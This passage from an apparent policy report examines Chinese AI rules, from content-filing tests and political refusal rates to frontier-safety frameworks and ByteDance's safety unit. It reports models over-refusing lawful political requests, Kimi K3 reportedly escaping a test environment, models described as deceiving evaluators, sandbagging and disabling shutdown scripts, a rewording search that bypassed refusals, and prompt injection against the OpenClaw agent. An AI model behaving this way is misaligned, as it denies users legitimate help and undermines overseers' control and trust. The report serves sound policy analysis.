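| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

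The developer can spread the remaining 870 questions over the list as it likes. Eight of the risks are listed as political, although only three are narrowly so: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The other five are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Another five risks on the list are commercial, such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

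The list of 31 risks has no entry for frontier risks such as weapons knowledge, cyberattack skills, deception of testers or escape from human control. A careful developer might fit a recipe for a pathogen under promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health or producing content that the law prohibits. The political headings can also be read broadly. The China Media Project examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped write, and found that the questions treated academic research and public artwork as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism".

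In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass mark for this clause. The 2025 standard omits the clause from its requirements and does not include these dangers in its list of risks. TC260 covers them in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and sets no test for filing. A lab comparing the two versions could reasonably conclude that testing for frontier risks will not decide whether it can launch.

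Two more question banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. One has at least 500 questions it should refuse, covering the political and discrimination risks, and the other has at least 500 it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses every political question will therefore fail, so the developer has to teach it to discuss the Party's history acceptably, which is harder than teaching it to refuse.

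### Scoring a model

The table shows how the start-up's model scores in two rounds of testing. The sample sizes and pass marks are the minimums in the 2025 standard, but the scores are invented.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First round | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, checked by hand | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 940 (94%) | 930 (93%) |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 935 (93.5%) | 925 (92.5%) |
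| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 291 (97%) | 286 (95.3%) |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 24 (8%) | 12 (4%) |

The model fails the first round because it refuses too many harmless questions. Retraining makes it refuse fewer questions, which slightly lowers its scores on the other three tests, but it then passes all four. On the third test, it exceeds the minimum of 285 refusals by only one. A failed item does not necessarily end an application. The 2024 document allowed a company to report that it met the requirements "partially", as long as it explained the failure and how it planned to correct it.

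Suppose the start-up's engineers voluntarily add 40 questions about dangerous pathogens to their bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. If the model answered all of them dangerously, its score would fall by about two points and it would still pass. A pooled pass mark of 90% makes sense for offensive remarks, where a few failures do limited harm, but it is a poor measure for bioweapons, where one useful answer to the wrong person could be a disaster.

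### What the rules do to political answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for most models. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one from before the Measures took effect.

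The models differed in accuracy as well as in refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, and one Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu think regulation is probably an important cause of these differences, but stress that their comparison cannot prove it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a tighter design, writing 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in sets of three that differed only in setting: China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86% of the English requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. For example, Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the same petition was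 set in a Chinese city, it directed the user to official channels.

The four models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (60% against 33%), even when the organisers supported the government. These results closely fit the Measures' focus on "social mobilization", but they do not show at what stage of development the behaviour arose. Four American models in the same experiment also refused more often when the setting was China (23% against 0%).

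Training data may explain some of the American pattern. Fortune (2026) reported research suggesting that China's controlled information environment also affects models built elsewhere, though there was no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them. A July 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board, which HRIC summarises, found that ten leading models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones.

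In HRIC's own, simpler test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989 and suggested a change of topic, but gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump. HRIC does not give the number of prompts or repetitions, so the test illustrates the pattern but does not measure how often it occurs.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked models on a broad range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of questions in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals clustered on topics such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. Most users would rarely notice the controls, which probably explains how Chinese models can succeed commercially despite heavy censorship.

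The result in Liu and colleagues' paper most relevant to frontier safety comes from an automated search for ways to reword political requests that the Chinese models had refused in English. The search found rewordings that got the forbidden help in 74.5% of cases. This figure is preliminary, and the requests concerned matters such as election manipulation and surveillance rather than weapons. Still, the national standard tests refusals with a fixed bank of questions, so a lab can pass even if persistent users can get around its model's refusals.

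### Political words and insecure code

Content control might also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known evidence. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of one line in the instructions that described whom the code was for. It ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and used an AI judge to score the security of the code.

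R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of those cases, it planned the full task in its reasoning before declining.

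CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights with no outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. DeepSeek's own service adds a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the API, and the service sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained behaviour but not the filter, which stays on DeepSeek's servers.

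The finding about insecure code is less certain than the finding about refusals. Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. With 121 versions, a few would stand out by chance, and CrowdStrike does not report a correction for this. A human checked 85 of the judge's scores and found it 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. CrowdStrike also ran Western models for comparison but, as Lawfare pointed out, did not report how they did on the Tibet prompt. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly, which makes a chance result less likely. However, R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

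CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. R1 may have learned negative associations with certain groups and then written worse code when prompts mentioned them. CrowdStrike acknowledges that this is a guess. If it is right, political training can make a model less safe without anyone at the lab noticing. The filing tests would not catch the problem, because insecure code is not among the 31 risks.

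### Whether content testing helps frontier safety

A lab that has been through this process has question banks, software that classifies bad answers, staff who monitor the service and a procedure for retesting after important updates. The 2025 standard also requires regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and continuous monitoring for malicious inputs. Engineers could add questions about pathogens or malware to the same testing system within days.

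The government could also extend this process to frontier risks. China's launch rules don't require companies to plan for a system that escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths, as California's AI law does. But China already has a test before launch, an office that receives the results and managers who sign for them, so adding a bank of questions about these risks would require a new standard but not a new institution.

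But some of these tools would be of limited use for frontier safety testing. Content tests check whether an answer is acceptable, while frontier tests mostly measure what a model can do, such as help a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure or break into a computer network by itself. Frontier tests need biologists, security specialists and realistic test environments, which a team of content reviewers doesn't have. A filter on the company's servers also does nothing once the company has published the weights.

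The legal minimum of content work is small enough for even a small start-up to handle, which weakens the argument that it takes scarce staff away from frontier safety. For a text-only model, staff must check 1,000 answers, 600 refusal questions and 4,000 items of training data by hand. At one minute each, that would take one person about 93 hours, or under twelve working days.

The work around the tests probably takes more effort than the tests themselves. The start-up in the example had to retrain its model to refuse enough without refusing too much. Besides refreshing its questions, it would need to update its list of at least 10,000 keywords every week and be ready for the CAC's audits. The engineers who shape a model's behaviour do much of the retraining, and a lab would want the same people to build defences against misuse. If a politically embarrassing answer can get the service suspended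 and a weak defence against misuse cannot, managers will tend to assign these engineers to political compliance first. The crowding-out argument is more convincing for these few specialists than for safety budgets as a whole.

A filing can also take the place of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that has passed an official *anquan* assessment can tell customers, investors and its own board that the state has checked its model, and few of them will ask which risks the assessment covered. According to HRIC, Zhipu claimed in July 2026 that its model could match Mythos, from the US lab Anthropic, at finding security holes in software. None of the 31 risks in the standard covers that skill, so a model could have it and still pass every test.

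## What the government asks for beyond content control

A lab that has completed its filing still faces other demands. Officials want AI to spread quickly through the economy and to run on Chinese chips, and since 2024 they have also asked developers to guard against loss of control and biological misuse. None of these demands has a pass mark like those in the content tests. The pressure each demand puts on a lab depends on whom it binds and what officials can withhold from a company that ignores it.

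### Adoption targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI+ initiative in August 2025. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) calls it an umbrella strategy rather than a single funding programme. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its headline targets are for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets bind officials, not companies, so no lab breaks a law if China misses them.

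The pressure reaches labs through customers. A ministry or city that needs adoption projects buys AI systems, subsidises them or presses state-owned enterprises to use them. Most labs welcome this because it brings revenue. State Security Minister Chen Yixin put AI use at more than 500 million users and 140 trillion tokens a day by June 2026 (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than anyone reads, so companies' software and agents probably account for most of it.

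Adoption targets reward speed more than care. A hospital that installs an agent raises the adoption rate even if nobody has tested the agent properly, and officials get no credit when a lab waits. Buyers want products that work, so the targets may encourage labs to reduce errors and leaks of customer data. But the targets give a lab no reason to check whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, because a hospital would never notice if the lab skipped that check.

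The government's wish for speed also limits what a lab can say in public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the US lab Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), an analyst at the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. A Chinese founder who endorsed Amodei's plan would be siding with a foreign competitor against his own government's policy.

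### Domestic chips

Officials also press labs to use Chinese chips, mostly through informal guidance. In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The trouble delayed a launch planned for May.

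The newspaper described encouragement rather than an order, and DeepSeek could return to Nvidia when the attempt failed. DeepSeek had no significant state investors at the time. State investors have since supplied more than a quarter of its latest funding round, which would make similar encouragement harder to refuse.

The pressure is stronger on projects the state funds. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, sees Beijing's hard line on Nvidia imports as part of a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries will use. By that reasoning, Chinese leaders would accept slower models for a while in return for independence. Companies are adapting, and Sixth Tone reported that some at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 were working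 to make models trained mainly on Nvidia chips run better on Chinese ones.

DeepSeek was waiting for working hardware, so its delay does not count as putting safety first. The delay may even have hurt safety work, since engineers rescuing a training run cannot also study what the model might do. Scarce computing power affects safety work more directly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation, along with training and everyday use, among the tasks for which Chinese labs lack leading chips. Testing an agent thoroughly can mean running it for hours on thousands of tasks, and a lab short of chips has to take that computing time from training or from paying customers.

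Official usage of *anquan* also covers self-reliance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists foreign countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools among the risks to AI infrastructure. A company that moves its work to Huawei hardware can therefore present the move as a safety measure, although it does nothing to reduce frontier risk.

### Loss of control and biological misuse in three frameworks

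The AI Safety Governance Framework is the main official text on frontier risk. TC260 has published a version each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance.

| Version | Loss of control | What is new for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | Principles and general advice |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | More than 30 measures, from development to everyday use |
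| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have already resisted shutdown and hidden their abilities from testers | A separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the framework's first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Under version 2.0, for example, developers should be able to go back to an earlier version of a model, check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keep logs during operation. The technical measures also include kill switches. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a later expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the framework's new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

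The largest change in 3.0 is that it treats loss of control as a present concern as well as a future one. TC260 lists models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, conceal their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its progress may exceed what people can foresee and control.

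TC260 lists this behaviour with hallucination and biased data among the risks inherent in the technology, which developers are expected to fix. It lists the more general risk of AI escaping human control separately, among the secondary risks to society. Lab engineers could now cite an official document when asking for time to test whether their model behaves differently if it detects that it is being watched.

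Biological misuse appeared in the texts at the same time but has received less attention. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training material. Version 2.0 repeated the warning about weapons knowledge. In September 2026, days before the third version came out, the CAC flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Other parts of the government have been slower. An arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals, but *AI Safety in China* noted that the white paper left out other ways AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

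A developer that ignores the Framework breaks no law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called 2.0 non-binding but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that 3.0 was not mandatory either. He added that regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that following it would earn users' trust.

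Officials do not yet have a full system for taking those measurements. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft 3.0, described a combination of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC data and technology centre, said regular professional testing was still missing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He did not list tests for deception or dangerous biological knowledge among the gaps.

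In the principles of 3.0, TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and describes research into shared rules for catastrophic risks as work still to be done. A lab can read the document both as a reason to test for deception and as a reason not to let testing delay a launch.

### From guidance to standards

Guidance can become binding in practice once TC260 turns it into a standard and the CAC relies on that standard, as happened with the content tests. In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group (WG9), whose tasks include proposing a system of AI safety standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the head of one frontier lab now leads the drafting of standards for all of them. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results,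 according to *AI Safety in China*.

The four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state centre that evaluates information security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Most of these bodies specialise in hacking and data leaks. The priorities TC260 published in April reflect this focus and include agent safety, guardrails, grading the risks of AI applications, chatbots with human-like personalities and protection of personal data. Agent safety and guardrails could cover frontier risks, but the priorities don't explicitly include biological misuse or loss of control.

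Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that WG9's second meeting, in May 2026, drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards. Companies will have plenty of chances to shape these standards, as they did with the content standards.

CAICT's own testing programme gives reason to be cautious about plans. Its first AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the published updates then shrank, and that the one for early 2025 dealt only with hallucination. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the benchmark. Its first results that year were about agents on phones and other devices, and the test categories it announced for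 the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT also often publishes results without naming the models, so labs don't lose customers when their models do badly.

### Laws, ethics committees and courts

The amended Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of any text in this section but one of the smallest effects on labs. The amendments, which took effect in January 2026, added an article on AI in which the state promises to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. According to *AI Safety in China*, the article is mainly a policy signal and creates no new binding duties for developers.

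Ethics review places a firmer duty on companies. Under trial rules in force since December 2023, an organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive fields must set up an ethics committee of at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the organisation. Two kinds of AI project also need a second review by outside experts: systems that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk.

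The second of these could cover some dangerous agents. A general-purpose model is harder to classify, because its developer can say it was not built for any particular risky use. The company also appoints its own committee, and the rules do not specify which capabilities should concern the members. DeepSeek has such a committee, which shows that it complies with the rules but reveals little about how hard the members question a project. CAICT has considered opening a service centre for AI ethics reviews, and AI Safety in China wrote in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that it expected such efforts to supply much of the missing operational detail.

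The government has been more specific about agents. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other bodies asked developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures are close to frontier safety, although they would also make sense for an agent that merely deletes the wrong files.

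Three groups of legal scholars have drafted broader AI laws, but the drafts have no legal force. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences goes furthest on frontier risk, proposing that developers monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want a legal framework with safety standards, risk warnings and accountability for extreme risks. The third group, at Nanjing University, published a short "basic law" in April 2026 that would leave the details to later regulation.

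It is unclear whether the legislature will take up any of these drafts. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, but that research is still some way from producing a bill. On 1 December, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a People's Daily essay by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, called for better rules on grading risks, assessing compliance and assigning legal liability. A regulator would need such rules to enforce frontier safety.

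Courts are another route, and the Supreme People's Court took up fault and liability in AI cases in a 2026 opinion. Chinese tort law generally bases liability on fault, so a victim would need to show that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. A judge might treat the Framework as evidence of what a careful developer does, which would give it some legal weight even though it isn't binding. The threat of damages works best for harms that are common and easy to trace, such as a false statement about a named person. It works poorly for a pandemic or a large cyberattack, where the damage could exceed everything the lab owns.

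### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi Jinping made four points in his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). They covered openness and innovation, including open source; safety; respect between civilisations; and global governance. On safety, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same passage, he objected to countries that overstretch the concept of national security in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls.

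Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, agreed that safety had moved up Xi's agenda but disagreed about what he meant by it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, said the speech contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. She did not think this showed that Chinese leaders share foreign safety researchers' worries about alignment, which is whether a model's goals match those of its developers. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

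Arcesati found a hint of a more technical concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. Framework 3.0, published two months later, supports that reading, because TC260 lists deceiving testers among the inherent risks. TC260 also copied Xi's sentence about laws, monitoring, warning and response almost word for word into its principle on preventing loss of control. Officials treated the speech as an instruction, and experts then added technical content that Xi had not mentioned.

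Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group compared the speech with earlier ones, in which safety tended to come near the end or be mentioned only briefly. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged, leaders saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem, but now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to address foreign concerns if it wants to lead. On this explanation, Beijing has a reason to promote safety, but if its main aim is credibility abroad, a well-written framework and an international conference may be enough, even if no lab delays a release.

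Schaefer expected more concrete results, including more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers can release. She also noted that Xi had recommitted China to open source despite the safety concerns. These two aims are hard to combine for the most capable models.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

An essay by Chen, the minister of state security, appeared in the magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信) on 13 September 2026, one day before TC260 released Framework 3.0. Chen opens by telling readers, in Cowhig's translation, to treat AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese finance portal, lists his six categories of risk.

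| Risk | Chen's main concern |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up opposition |
| Cyberattack and defence | Models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make attacks on vital infrastructure cheaper |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies mine Chinese data, and Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products |
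| Technological imbalance | Other countries use export controls and closed systems to hold rivals back |
| Social governance | Algorithms are opaque, responsibility is unclear and laws lag behind the technology |
| Military affairs | AI moves from a supporting part to a key role on the battlefield |

Neither biological misuse nor AI escaping human control has its own category in the list. Most of the threats come from outside China: hostile forces, foreign spies, American models and export controls. A Chinese lab that read the list for guidance would conclude that it should keep its model from producing political rumours, protect its data and help China catch up, but it would find little reason to check its own model for deception.

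The cyber category is a partial exception. Chen writes about American models, but a Chinese model with the same skills would be just as useful to a criminal attacking a Chinese power grid. If the ministry applies its concern to Chinese models too, labs will have to test for hacking skills and limit access to them. The ministry could equally conclude from the essay that China needs a Mythos of its own.

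The order of the list is some evidence of Chen's priorities, but his job is to protect the political system, and he would probably put that first in an essay on any technology. The essay is therefore better evidence of what his ministry wants than of how the whole leadership ranks its priorities. A lab still cannot dismiss it as one opinion among many, because the Ministry of State Security, unlike TC260, can investigate the lab's staff. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, goes further and treats the AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

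### Mixed signals and campaigns

Lab managers therefore get mixed messages from the government. The planning ministry wants more agents in use, the security ministry warns about them, and TC260 wants them tested while calling innovation the first priority. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, observed at the Shanghai conference that officials use careful language on stage and leave companies to interpret it. Companies have to guess which message officials will hold them to when something goes wrong.

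OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that Chinese users nicknamed "the lobster", is a good example. It spread quickly in early 2026, which was what the adoption targets were meant to encourage. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national cyber emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program.

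The industry ministry promotes agents under AI+, but it was also the first to warn about OpenClaw. No agency banned it, and the warnings gradually became practical advice. The episode shows how fast Chinese officials can act on a safety problem when the product is popular and the problem is visible. The problems that got this response, leaked passwords and hijacked computers, were already affecting ordinary users, who would not complain if a model quietly did worse on a dangerous-capability test.

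Chinese regulators often enforce rules in campaigns, with months of intensive checks on one theme followed by a quieter period. The CAC's 2026 campaign against AI products that broke its rules is typical. Campaigns suit a regulator with many companies to watch and few staff. They also let a ministry show its superiors quick results, because offending chatbots and unlabelled videos are easy to find and count.

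It makes sense for companies to assign people to the current campaign's topic and move them when it ends. Frontier safety needs steadier work. A team that studies deception may take a year to build a good test, and it has to repeat the test on each new model. A campaign could still help if it followed a serious accident, because every lab would suddenly need results to show an inspector. Labs that had already done the work would have a considerable advantage.

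### How strong the demand for frontier safety is

Frontier safety now counts as a political demand under the broad definition. The top leader has asked for AI to stay under human control, the CAC oversees a framework that describes models deceiving their testers, and a national working group is drafting standards. None of this existed before 2024. A lab that tests for loss of control today is doing something officials have asked for in writing, and it can expect approval.

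The main objection is that no Chinese lab is publicly known to have been punished for neglecting frontier safety. Regulators have suspended services, fined companies and removed apps over content, data and competition. In August 2026 news broke that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 described this kind of behaviour a month later. China is not publicly known to have penalised Moonshot.

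Labs had hardly any rules to break, so the absence of punishment is weaker evidence than it seems. Regulators may also have raised concerns with companies in private. The lack of rules is still the government's choice. TC260 took less than eight months to turn the 2023 generative AI measures into limits on training data. The Framework covered loss of control in September 2024, but 27 months later, no lab has to pass a test for it before a launch.

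Part of that gap exists because unacceptable answers are easy to count, while experts everywhere still disagree about how to measure deception or decide how much biological knowledge is too much. That difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, because regulators could have required labs to run tests of their own choice and report the results, without setting a pass mark. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. If officials shared that view, their reluctance to slow companies down would make sense.

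In July 2026, Lu described Chinese policy as emphasising the safety of applications and making only "modest requirements" of foundation models, and this still holds in December. A lab that works on frontier safety gains official approval, but it faces little penalty if it doesn't, whereas a failure on content can close its service. Labs would have a stronger reason to do the safety work if the CAC made one of WG9's standards part of the filing process, because a lab that skipped the tests could then be prevented from launching.

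## Safety teams, research and internal rules at the labs

Officials ask for frontier safety but do not yet require it, so each lab largely decides how many people and chips to assign to it. The labs publish little about either. The most detailed disclosure so far came from ByteDance in October 2026.

### ByteDance's safety department

Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, said in an internal email that it was setting up a department called Model-Alignment and Preparedness. Preparedness, a term OpenAI also uses, means getting ready for dangerous abilities before a model has them. Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) reports that the department takes in Seed's former Responsible AI team and part of its chatbot team. Its staff will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests, train models to follow the rules, develop protective systems and monitor risks.

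The remit includes frontier risk, which is not true of every *anquan* team. It covers AI agent safety and the prevention of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the email also promised more open collaboration with outside researchers and third-party evaluators.

Seed then advertised ten research jobs in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. If ByteDance keeps that promise, the computing power could easily cost more than the ten salaries. But outsiders cannot check how much computing time the team gets, or what happens when a product launch needs the same chips.

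Yan Lin, who runs the department, reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The safety staff therefore work close to the people who train the models and can ask for changes before a model is finished. But Wu is also responsible for how well ByteDance's models compete, and Yan has no publicly known way to take a disagreement about a release to someone above Wu.

Yan previously led alignment for ByteDance's Doubao models. Caixin explains that alignment in a chatbot affects whether answers comply with the rules and the quality of the values they express. Some of the department's staff therefore probably know content security well. This should help them build tests quickly, but it makes them the obvious people to borrow when the CAC starts a content campaign.

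ByteDance had created another department with "safety" in its name two months earlier. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) describes a company-wide unit at the same level as Seed, led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. The department grew out of a data team set up in 2023 and reportedly finds, generates, cleans and grades training data. Data work can reduce frontier risk, for example by keeping dangerous virology out of a training set, but TechNode does not report that the department does this. Counting both departments as frontier safety would overstate what ByteDance spends on it.

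### Why ByteDance acted

Seed gives a largely commercial reason for its safety work. It told applicants that safety and alignment had become core capabilities that determine whether models can be deployed at scale. This makes sense for agents, because businesses will not give an agent access to their accounts if it ignores its limits. It is a weaker explanation for the work on biological and nuclear risks, since few customers would notice if ByteDance skipped that work.

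Accidents elsewhere may also have influenced ByteDance Seed's decision to create a safety and alignment department. *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) relays a report by The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, which cited frequent cyberattacks and other incidents caused by escaped agents as background to the decision.

Official guidance had also changed about a month before the news of the department, when TC260 published version 3.0 of its Framework, which warned of models that obtain system permissions without authorisation. Seed's email set the goal of models that complete tasks within "safety and authorization constraints". The similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because everyone who builds agents worries about permissions. Other Chinese labs had the same Framework and announced nothing comparable, so guidance alone cannot explain ByteDance's decision. ByteDance also had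 advertising profits to pay for the department, and a serious safety team may help it recruit researchers in California.

ByteDance's department is not yet evidence that the company puts safety first. The department pleases officials, and ByteDance is not known to have delayed a model or lost revenue because of it.

### Safety staff at the other labs

According to The Paper, Seed was the first frontier lab in China with a standalone safety and alignment department. If so, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek had no such department in October 2026, though they may still have had safety staff. The Paper reported that most Chinese developers had put this work inside their general compliance systems.

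Compliance staff spend much of their time responding to the regulator, the CAC. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks talking to researchers and company leaders in China, says companies are in contact with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily. A specialist in dangerous capabilities who works in a compliance department will probably end up helping with that week's requests from the CAC.

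Alibaba has published the fullest account of this kind of work. In April 2025 it issued a report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* summarises its measures:

- During training, engineers fine-tune models on examples written to fit Chinese regulations and culture.
- Before release, an attack-and-defence platform called Moyu simulates real use, and a tool called RedChain generates attacks in several languages and over several turns of conversation.
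- In use, the system gives approved answers to common questions and screens other questions and answers for forbidden content.
- After release, automated detection and human reviewers deal with harmful content that gets through.

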